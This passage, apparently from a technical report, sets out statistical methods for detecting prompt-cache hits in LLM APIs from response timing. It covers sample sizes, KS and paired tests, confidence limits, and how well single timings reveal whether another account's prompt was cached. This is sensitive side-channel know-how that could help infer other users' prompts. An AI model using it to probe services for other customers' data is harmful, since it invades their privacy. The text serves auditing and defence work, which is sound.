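The problem is more serious with the common threshold of 0.05. Lumer and colleagues used it to compare three caching strategies with an uncached baseline for each of four models, which makes 12 comparisons of TTFT. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, 46% of such studies would find at least one significant difference even if caching had no effect, assuming the comparisons were independent.

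#### Costs and later changes

Testing an API with all three numbers of priming requests in one round used about 46 million prompt tokens, or $2.31 to $11.56 at the chat models' 2024 prices.

Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding API before the paper appeared. A year later, Fahey found no sign that two accounts using Fireworks directly shared a cache (p = 0.61), though the test used a different model. The table therefore doesn't show how these services behave now.

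### How many timings a test needs when only some attempts hit

When only a fraction f of the intended hits really hit, the gap between the cumulative curves shrinks to f times its full size. The full gap cannot be larger than 1, so apart from random variation, D cannot be larger than f. With n timings in each group, p is about exp(−n × D²), and reaching 10⁻⁸ takes about:

n = 18.4 / f²

This explains why some services needed 25 priming requests. The table below applies the formula to the earlier example of a service that spreads requests randomly across 35 machines.

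| Priming requests | Intended hits that really hit | Timings needed per group | Total requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 22,600 | 67,700 |
| 5 | 13.5% | 1,010 | 7,100 |
| 25 | 52% | 70 | 1,900 |

With 250 timings per group, only the test with 25 priming requests can succeed. It also needs the fewest requests overall, because the number of timings required is inversely proportional to the square of the hit rate.

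Timing had almost no chance of revealing the hits that Fahey found between OpenRouter customers at OpenAI. By the same formula, a test needs about 8,000 timings per group at a hit rate of 4.8%, and Fahey had 250.

These numbers assume that every real hit is faster than every miss. If the largest gap between real hits and misses is g, the test needs 18.4 / (f × g)² timings per group. With f = 4.8% and g = 0.5, that is about 32,000. At exactly this size, random variation would make roughly half of all tests fail, so the experimenter should add a margin. The SILENT tool by Dunsche and colleagues can estimate the sample size from the variation in a small set of trial measurements.

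### How other tests compare

The main alternatives differ in what they compare and in how well they cope with the irregular timings of a busy service.

| Test | What it compares | What it assumes | Effect of a few very slow responses | Effect of drifting load, if the groups are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | The largest gap between the cumulative curves | Independent timings | Small | Adds noise |
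| Rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) | How often a random hit is faster than a random miss | Independent timings | Small | Adds noise |
| t-test | The two means | Independent timings, with means that vary in a bell curve | Large | Adds noise |
| Permutation | Any statistic the experimenter chooses | Under the null hypothesis, the labels "hit" and "miss" are interchangeable | Depends on the statistic | Adds noise, unless labels are shuffled within pairs |
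| Paired sign test | How often a probe is faster than the miss next to it | Independent pairs | Small | Mostly cancels |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | The direction and rank of the differences within pairs | Independent pairs, with symmetrical differences | Small | Mostly cancels |
| Paired t-test | The mean difference within pairs | Independent pairs, with a mean that varies in a bell curve | Large | Mostly cancels |

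#### Slow responses and the t-test

The table below shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose a hit saves 50 ms and the timings in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 ms. The second column gives the approximate number of timings per group that each test needs to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸. The third column gives the number needed if 1% of the responses in each group also take an extra 5 seconds.

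| Test | Bell curves only | With 1% very slow responses |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | 570 | 6,800 |
| Rank-sum | 605 | 630 |
| KS | 1,050 | 1,070 |

When a cache hit shifts the whole distribution of response times by the same amount, the KS test needs nearly twice as many timings as the t-test or rank-sum test, because it uses only the point where the two cumulative distributions are furthest apart. But a few slow responses increase the number of timings the t-test needs twelvefold. The KS and rank-sum tests use only the order of the timings, so a 5-second response counts the same as any other late one.

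The t-test can also give too many false alarms. *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels* (Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues, 2024) compared a pair of identical timing distributions 1,000 times at a threshold that should give 9% false alarms. With 15,000 to 30,000 measurements per group, the t-test reported a difference in about 30% of the comparisons. With 500,000, the rate fell to 8.8%. On five other pairs of identical distributions, the rate stayed between 8.4% and 10.8%, so the problem depends on the data.

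Both the t-test and the rank-sum test can fail to detect a cache that speeds up some requests and delays others. Suppose half of the hits arrive 100 ms sooner than a typical miss, the other half queue for a busy machine and arrive 100 ms later, and misses vary by only a few milliseconds. The means are the same, and a random hit is faster than a random miss half the time. The KS test can still detect the cache, because half of the hits arrive before any miss, which creates a gap of about 0.5 between the two cumulative distributions.

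#### Permutation tests and random order

A permutation test keeps the measured times, shuffles the labels "hit" and "miss" among them many times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one. It works with any measure, such as the difference between medians. The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be, so reaching 10⁻⁸ takes about 100 million random shuffles, unless a formula can count all the possible shuffles, as it can for the KS test.

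The KS test normally assumes that the timings are independent, but on a real service they are not. One slow response often follows another because the same queue delays both. In simulations with positively correlated measurements, Dunsche and colleagues found that four common methods of detecting timing leaks all gave more false alarms than they should. SILENT avoids this by estimating how long the dependence lasts and resampling blocks of neighbouring measurements.

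Collecting hits and misses in random order largely prevents patterns in server load from biasing a cache audit. If the service does not cache, each request would take about the same time whichever label the experimenter gave it, so any pattern in the load is equally likely to favour either group. Gu and colleagues used random order, which justifies their exact p-values even if neighbouring timings were similar. This argument fails if the priming requests affect the probe in some way other than caching, for instance by keeping its connection open.

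#### Pairing neighbouring measurements

A paired test compares each probe only with the miss sent next to it, which removes most of the noise that drifting load adds to mixed samples. *Out of the Box Testing* (Kario, 2023), a study of timing attacks over networks, likens ignoring when measurements were taken to measuring temperatures in Phoenix in January and in Seattle in June, which could lead someone to conclude that Seattle is the hotter city.

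The sign test is the simplest paired test. The experimenter counts the pairs in which the probe was faster and calculates the probability of getting at least that many heads if a fair coin were flipped once per pair. With 250 pairs, the probe must be faster in at least 170 to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for how large each difference is relative to the others.

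Pairing greatly reduces the number of timings needed when the load changes slowly. Suppose the time of day adds between 0 and 1 second to every response, individual responses also vary with a standard deviation of 50 ms, and a hit saves 50 ms. The cumulative curves of the two groups are then at most about 0.05 apart, and the KS test needs around 7,400 timings per group. Within a pair, the slow change cancels out and the probe is faster 76% of the time, so the sign test needs only about 120 pairs. Fahey's alternating measurements were in pairs, so a paired test might have detected hits at OpenAI that the KS test missed.

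A well-chosen test cannot correct a flaw in the measurements. In Kario's first experiments, the client program behaved slightly differently depending on the kind of request. With 200,000 measurements, the sign test detected a difference in about eight of ten comparisons between identical requests, at a threshold that allowed only one false alarm in 10,000. Generating all the requests in advance and sending them with the same code solved the problem.

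Kario recommends adding "canary" probes, a separate group that should behave exactly like an existing one. In a cache audit, the experimenter could add a second group of misses by sending fresh random prompts, each after the usual number of unrelated priming requests. If the test finds a difference between the two groups of misses, something other than the cache is affecting the timings.

### Why a two-sided test can flag slower "hits"

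A two-sided KS test uses the largest gap in either direction, so it can give a highly significant result even when the intended hits are slower than the misses. Its p-value for a given gap is about twice the one-sided value.

Fahey's direct tests with a single account gave p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ at both Groq and Fireworks. Both values fit a two-sided test with a gap of 0.312, or 78 of 250 timings. The probes were faster on average at Fireworks but 306 ms slower at Groq. If the Groq probes were slower than the misses across the whole distribution, a one-sided test for faster hits would have given a p-value close to 1.

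A significant two-sided result shows that the two procedures produced different times, but caching may not be the cause. Without Groq's cached-token counts, a slower connection for the probes would explain the difference equally well. Responses can also be slower with caching when the client's strategy is unsuitable. In the agent tests by Lumer and colleagues, GPT-4o's TTFT was 8.8% longer when they cached the full context, including tool results that changed between sessions.

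An auditor should choose the direction of a one-sided test before looking at the data, because picking whichever direction looks better afterward doubles the rate of false alarms. An auditor who also wants to detect delays can use a two-sided test and report which group was faster.

### What a null result leaves open

A high p-value means only that the data do not contradict the null hypothesis, so it does not show that the service has no cache or that two accounts have separate caches. Dunsche and colleagues explain that no number of measurements can prove that two unknown distributions are identical, because the true difference could always be so small that the test would usually miss it.

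Cache hits often make only a small difference to timing on busy servers. *Where the Savings Go* (2026), a study of how well providers can hide cache hits, replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure service as background load on the researchers' own server. In one run, at a quarter and half of the server's capacity, a hit on 1,024 tokens changed the probe's median time by only 1 to 16 ms, while the times had a standard deviation of 43 to 91 ms. If the times were normally distributed, a test would need about 850 timings per group to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸ with the most favourable combination of these figures, and nearly a million with the least favourable.

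In these experiments, an auditor who timed only the probes would probably not have detected the cache hits, but the timings of other requests sent along with the probe revealed them. Some probes also missed because the server had already evicted the prefix. When the cache was about half full, this happened in 2% to 11% of the trials meant to hit. When it was 94% full, this rose to 26% to 32%.

#### How large a gap could still be there

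A null result becomes more useful when the experimenter calculates how large a gap the data leave possible. With n timings in each group, an approximate 95% upper limit for the true gap is:

upper limit = D + 1.645 / √(2n)

With 250 timings per group, the second term is 0.074. Gu and colleagues' result for DeepSeek corresponds to a D of about 0.03, so the true gap for prompts of 5,000 tokens was probably below 0.11. Hits at DeepSeek may have been slightly faster than misses, but not by enough to distinguish the two clearly.

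The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much sharing the audit could have missed. For GPT-4o mini with one priming request, the observed gap between organisations was 0.06, with an upper limit of 0.13. The gap within one organisation was 0.41. The timings therefore could not rule out that requests from another organisation hit the cache about a third as often as requests from the same one, although OpenAI's documentation made this unlikely.

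The comparison within one organisation was also a positive control, because it showed that the method could detect hits on this service. Without such a control, even a low upper limit would be weak evidence about sharing, because hits on this service might save no time.

Kario (2025) proposes a similar standard for declaring software free of timing leaks. The test must be negative, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference must be narrower than one processor cycle. If the interval is wider, the experimenter needs more data. A cache audit has no such natural limit, so the auditor has to decide in advance how small a difference can be ignored.

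#### When a significant difference is too small to matter

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because almost any flaw in the experiment can produce a significant result. With 8,000 timings per group, a gap of 0.048 between the cumulative distributions is enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁸. If response times have a standard deviation of 100 ms, a constant difference of 12 ms between two accounts' connections produces a gap that large without any caching.

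For this reason, SILENT lets the experimenter set a tolerance, Δ. Its null hypothesis is that none of the compared quantiles, such as the medians, differ by more than Δ. With Δ = 20 ms, a difference of 12 ms would not count as evidence of a cache, however many timings there were. Running an ordinary significance test and then checking that the measured difference exceeds Δ is not a valid substitute, because random variation can push the measured difference above Δ when the true difference is just below it.

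### Simpler statistics for cached-token counts

If the API reports cached-token counts, an experimenter does not need to compare distributions to detect caching. If the experimenter sends long, fresh random prefixes and has ruled out retries and text shared by all prompts, a single positive count shows a hit. The experimenter needs statistics only to estimate how often hits occur on a given route.

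An exact binomial interval gives the range of hit rates that fit the observed number of hits. The table shows 95% intervals for several results from Sun and colleagues and from Fahey.

| Probes with a hit | Hit rates that fit the result |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 12 of 250 | about 2.5% to 8% |
| 0 of 250 | 0% to 1.5% |

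Three or five negative trials are weak evidence on their own that a service doesn't share its cache, since a service that shared it in a third of all cases could easily produce them. If the hit rate is 4.8%, an experimenter using cached-token counts needs 61 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one hit. The KS test needs about 8,000 timings in each group to detect the same hit rate.

Two small groups of trials can give good evidence that a setting affects cache hits. At one provider, Sun and colleagues randomly assigned trials to different combinations of credential and namespace, a label that separates cache entries. One account read the other's entry in all five trials where both used the same credential and namespace, and in none of the five where either differed. An exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible for groups of this size. In every trial, the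 account that had stored the prefix could read it again afterwards, so the misses were not caused by a failure to cache.

These intervals assume that the trials are independent and that the hit rate stays the same. Five probes sent within a few seconds may all reach the same machine and then provide little more information than one. Using a new prefix for each trial and spreading the trials over several hours makes the independence assumption more realistic.

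## How reliably can one response be classified as a hit?

Timing alone is often only weak evidence of whether one response was a cache hit. In tests by Sun and Xiao on busy servers, at most about 62% of guesses from a single timing were correct, even for hits on 7,168 tokens. On two nearly idle machines with a different model, about 92% were correct. If hits are rare, even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the responses it flags as hits.

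### Why it is easier to show that a service caches

One response provides a single timing, so it can be classified reliably only if a hit saves a lot of time compared with the usual variation in timings. A statistical test can detect a smaller difference between hits and misses because it combines hundreds of timings.

For example, the gap of 0.272 that passed the 2024 audit's strict threshold allows at most 64% correct guesses about individual responses. With 8,000 timings per group, a gap of 0.048 would pass, but only 52% of guesses would be correct, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

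These percentages apply to the simplest classifier, which calls a response a hit if the first token arrives within a fixed time t. Its quality depends on the following rates:

- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of hits that it classifies as hits.
- The false positive rate is the share of misses that it classifies as hits.
- Precision is the share of responses classified as hits that really are hits.

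At threshold t, the true positive rate is H(t), the share of hits that have arrived by then. The false positive rate is M(t), the same share for misses. If hits and misses are equally likely, the classifier is correct with this probability:

½ × H(t) + ½ × (1 − M(t)) = (1 + H(t) − M(t)) / 2

The single-probe advantage of the threshold is therefore H(t) − M(t), the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Its maximum over all thresholds t is the one-sided KS statistic D. With a D of 0.40, for example, the best threshold classifies 70% of responses correctly.

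An experimenter who picks the best threshold for a sample of timings and then counts errors in the same sample underestimates the error rate, because the threshold partly fits random variation. It is safer to choose the threshold on one half of the timings and count errors in the other half.

More complicated rules can do better than a single threshold if some hits arrive late. If half of the hits arrive well before every miss and the other half well after, a single threshold is correct 75% of the time, but a rule that also counts very late responses as hits is almost always correct. No rule can have an advantage above 1 minus the overlap of the two distributions. In *Mirage*, a paper on disguising cache hits, Yan and Zhang (2026) estimate this limit by training classifiers and calculating 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hits classified correctly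 and the share of misses classified correctly. The estimate can be too low, since a better classifier might detect differences that the trained ones did not.

### Average precision in the 2024 audit

A strict threshold produces few false positives but fails to detect many hits, and a loose one does the opposite. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. To calculate it, the experimenter ranks the responses from fastest to slowest, moves the threshold down the list and plots precision against recall at each point. Average precision is the area under this curve. It is about 0.5 for a random ranking with equal numbers of hits and misses, and 1 for a perfect ranking.

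The table gives the average precisions that Gu and colleagues found for 5,000-token prompts with a 95% shared prefix, at the widest level of cache sharing they detected. The last column is derived from the gap in the corresponding KS test. All times are client-side except Replicate's, which are server-side.

| API | Average precision | Gap | Correct guesses at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
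| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.57 | 78% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.84 | 0.52 | 76% |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | 0.80 | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.41 | 71% |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.38 | 69% |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 65% |

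Most of the scores are near 0.8. Some of the intended hits were really misses, so real hits may have been easier to recognise than the scores suggest.

The shape of the precision-recall curves supports this. Gu and colleagues report near-perfect precision up to moderate recall, so the fastest responses were almost all hits. If hits and misses had followed equally wide bell curves with a gap of 0.41, precision would already have dropped to 88% at a recall of 20%. The curves fit better if 41% of the intended hits were faster than every miss and the rest were ordinary misses. That mixture would give an average precision of 0.78, which matches the measured value for OpenAI's embedding model. The same calculation comes within 0.03 of the measured score for all nine APIs. On such a service, a very fast response is good evidence of a hit, but a slow one may only mean that the request went to a machine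 without the cached prefix.

Gu and colleagues also tested how the score depends on prompt length, using Llama models at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate. The score was stable above roughly 1,000 tokens and fell towards chance for shorter prompts, both for exact repeats and for prompts with a 95% shared prefix. It also fell towards chance when they shortened only the matching part of a 1,000-token prompt. In preliminary experiments, they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token. The 1,000-token threshold applies to small models on 2024 servers, and faster servers may need longer matches.

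### Detecting one token on a quiet server

In laboratory tests, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) could distinguish a hit from a miss when only a single token was cached. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* describes these tests, which used an early version of SGLang on a local server with A100 GPUs. They calculated that computing one token with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B takes about 0.45 ms. They timed each prompt alongside a known miss and classified it by the difference between the two times, which removes the effect of slow changes in server speed.

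On 4,000 hits and 4,000 misses, this classifier had a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 10%, an advantage of 0.78. The team then timed each prompt ten times and classified it as a hit only if more than five timings looked like hits. This raised the true positive rate to 99% and lowered the false positive rate to 0.3%. These rates come from a local connection in 2024. A client on the internet would have to detect the same 0.45 ms difference among delays that vary by tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

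Yan and Zhang found that timing the later tokens of a response barely improved classification. On a server that handled one request at a time, they recorded the arrival times of 16 output tokens from Llama-3-8B. The area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random hit above a random miss, was 0.98 with the TTFT alone and 0.99 with the whole stream. The gaps between tokens gave an AUC of 0.90 on their own, which is surprising because a hit should mainly shorten the wait for the first token.

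### One timing on a busy server

Sun and Xiao tested detection under steady traffic on their L40S machines. In comparison runs without any protection, published in November 2026, a trial went as follows:

1. A new account sends a prefix of 2,048 or 7,168 tokens with a random ending. In a random half of the trials, this is the prefix under test, and in the others it is a different one.
2. The account receives its first token, and 0.2 seconds later a second new account sends the prefix under test with another random ending.
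3. The experimenters record the TTFT of this second request, the probe.

In every trial, the machines also handled four unrelated requests. Sun and Xiao chose a time threshold using half of the probes and measured its advantage on the other half. The table gives 95% upper bounds on that advantage.

| Length of the hit | 2 machines | 4 machines | 8 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 0.093 | 0.054 | 0.022 |
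| 7,168 tokens | 0.249 | 0.216 | 0.186 |

For the longer hits, the advantage was between 0.17 and 0.22, so about 60% of guesses were correct. Routing may explain the decline in larger clusters, since more hits there run on a different machine from the one a miss would have used.

#### What the noise bound means

An upper bound is usually above zero even if hits and misses take exactly the same time, because it includes a margin for chance. Sun and Xiao therefore simulated experiments with no timing difference and found the value that 95% of the upper bounds stayed below, which they call the noise bound. It depends only on the number of probes, because their method uses only the order of the timings. The noise bound is 0.088 for 1,000 probes of each kind, 0.069 for 1,600 and 0.029 for 7,400.

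The two-machine runs had about 1,500 to 1,600 probes of each kind. Their result for 7,168 tokens is far above the noise bound, but their result for 2,048 tokens, 0.093, is only slightly above it. On eight machines, the result for 2,048 tokens is 0.022, which is within the noise. There is therefore no sign that these hits could be detected from single timings there, even though each hit saves about 167 ms of computing on these GPUs.

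#### How much the load matters

Routing between machines is only part of the difficulty. On a single busy machine, two runs with 7,168-token hits gave upper bounds of 0.316 and 0.334, so at least a third of the guesses were still wrong.

Detection was much easier under light load. With only two requests in progress, the advantage for detecting hits on 7,168 tokens was 0.84 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The change of model may account for part of the improvement.

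An observer can also correct for load. Sun and Xiao adjusted each probe's time by subtracting the median time of other probes sent in the same 30-second window. This raised the upper bound for 7,168-token hits from 0.249 to 0.446, which corresponds to 72% correct guesses. A client could try this with its own reference requests, but it would have to send enough of them to track changes in load.

### Very long prompts at commercial services

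Sun and Xiao compared long random prompts with 64-token prompts at three commercial services, and their results also show how well a single timing separates the two. The table gives the single-probe advantage, with ranges covering several experiments.

| Service and model | 16,384 tokens | 98,304 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.76 to 0.98 | 0.95 to 0.997 |
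| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.12 | 0.79 to 0.90 | not tested |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.43 | 0.97 to 0.99 | not tested |

Prompts of at least 98,304 tokens were easy to tell from very short ones, with an advantage of 0.76 to above 0.99. This comparison was a control for a different experiment and doesn't directly measure how well a client can detect hits. In most of the trials, every request missed the cache. In the rest, both prompts began with the same short cached prefix, so length was still the difference between them.

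A real test would compare two prompts of the same length, one cached and one not. The service has to receive and tokenize the full text in both cases, and loading the KV cache or waiting for the machine that holds it can reduce the time saved. The advantages in the table are therefore probably close to the best case for a hit on the whole prompt.

Even in the best case, classification is unreliable at moderate lengths. For a hit on 16,384 tokens at OpenAI, an advantage of 0.12 means that only 56% of guesses would be correct. However, the cached-token count in the same response would normally show the hit directly.

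### What happens when hits are rare

The advantage assumes that hits and misses are equally likely, which is seldom true outside an experiment. Suppose that a classifier has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that 1% of responses are hits. Among 10,000 responses:

- 100 are hits, and the classifier flags 60 of them.
- 9,900 are misses, and the classifier flags 495 of them.

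Only 60 of the 555 flagged responses are hits, so a flagged response has an 11% chance of being one. In general, if a share π of all responses are hits:

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The next table applies the formula to this classifier and to the two from Song and colleagues.

| Classifier | TPR | FPR | Precision, 1% hits | Precision, 10% hits | Precision, 50% hits |
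|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 5% | 11% | 57% | 92% |
| Song and colleagues, one timing | 88% | 10% | 8% | 49% | 90% |
| Song and colleagues, ten timings | 99% | 0.3% | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |

The classifier with one timing has a larger advantage than the one in the example (0.78 against 0.55), but its precision is lower because it flags twice as many misses. When hits are rare, a stricter threshold than the one with the best advantage is a better choice, although it overlooks more hits.

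The near-perfect precision in the 2024 audit also depends on its equal numbers of intended hits and misses. Even if a threshold flags none of 250 misses, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If recall is 40% and only 1% of responses are hits, precision could then be as low as 25%.

Customers who check their own caching usually have the opposite problem of mistaking hits for misses. If 90% of their requests hit, a response that the example classifier doesn't flag still has a 79% chance of being a hit. One slow response is therefore not enough reason to suspect that caching has failed.

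### When repeated measurements help

A client can time each response only once. Further requests, each with a fresh prefix, can show only whether requests of that kind hit the cache. If a hit saves 50 ms and timings have a standard deviation of 150 ms, averaging about 100 independent timings raises the share of correct guesses from 57% to 95%.

Sun and Xiao found a similar improvement on their servers. They corrected the timings for load and grouped probes that each had a different prefix. For 7,168-token hits, a single probe gave an advantage of 0.41 to 0.49, and combining 32 probes raised it to between 0.91 and 0.97.

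Detecting a small time saving takes far more measurements. The researchers also added an artificial 20 ms difference to timings recorded with their own protection switched on. Reaching an advantage of 0.5 took between 218 and 1,417 probes. The number of probes grows with the square of the ratio of noise to saving, so a 10 ms difference would take four times as many.

Repeats also help less if the same disturbance affects several of them. In Song and colleagues' tests, a single timing of a miss looked like a hit 10% of the time. If ten such timings were independent, more than five would look like hits in only about 0.015% of cases. The measured false positive rate was 0.3%, 20 times higher, so the errors probably tended to occur together. Spreading the measurements over a longer period should reduce this.

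Repeating the same prefix can pollute the cache, because the first probe may store the prefix and make all later ones hit. Yan and Zhang first avoided this by controlling what was in the cache. On an unprotected server with a 1.8-billion-parameter model, ten timings per prompt gave an AUC of 0.807, and 20 gave 0.962. In a separate test of their defence, they got an AUC of 0.975 from repeated probes when they artificially removed the effect of the earlier probes, and 0.501, no better than chance, when they left it in.

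Gu and colleagues say that Song and colleagues' laboratory results would be hard to repeat on a real service, partly because doing so requires clearing the cache between measurements.

Probing can also remove the target entry from the cache. Sun and Xiao sent eight different prompts of 7,168 tokens, one of which was cached, and picked the one with the shortest time to first token. This was the cached prompt in 24% to 31% of trials, compared with 12.5% by chance. The success rate was 42% to 65% when the cached prompt was sent first, but only 9% to 18% when it was among the last three, probably because the earlier probes had evicted its entry.
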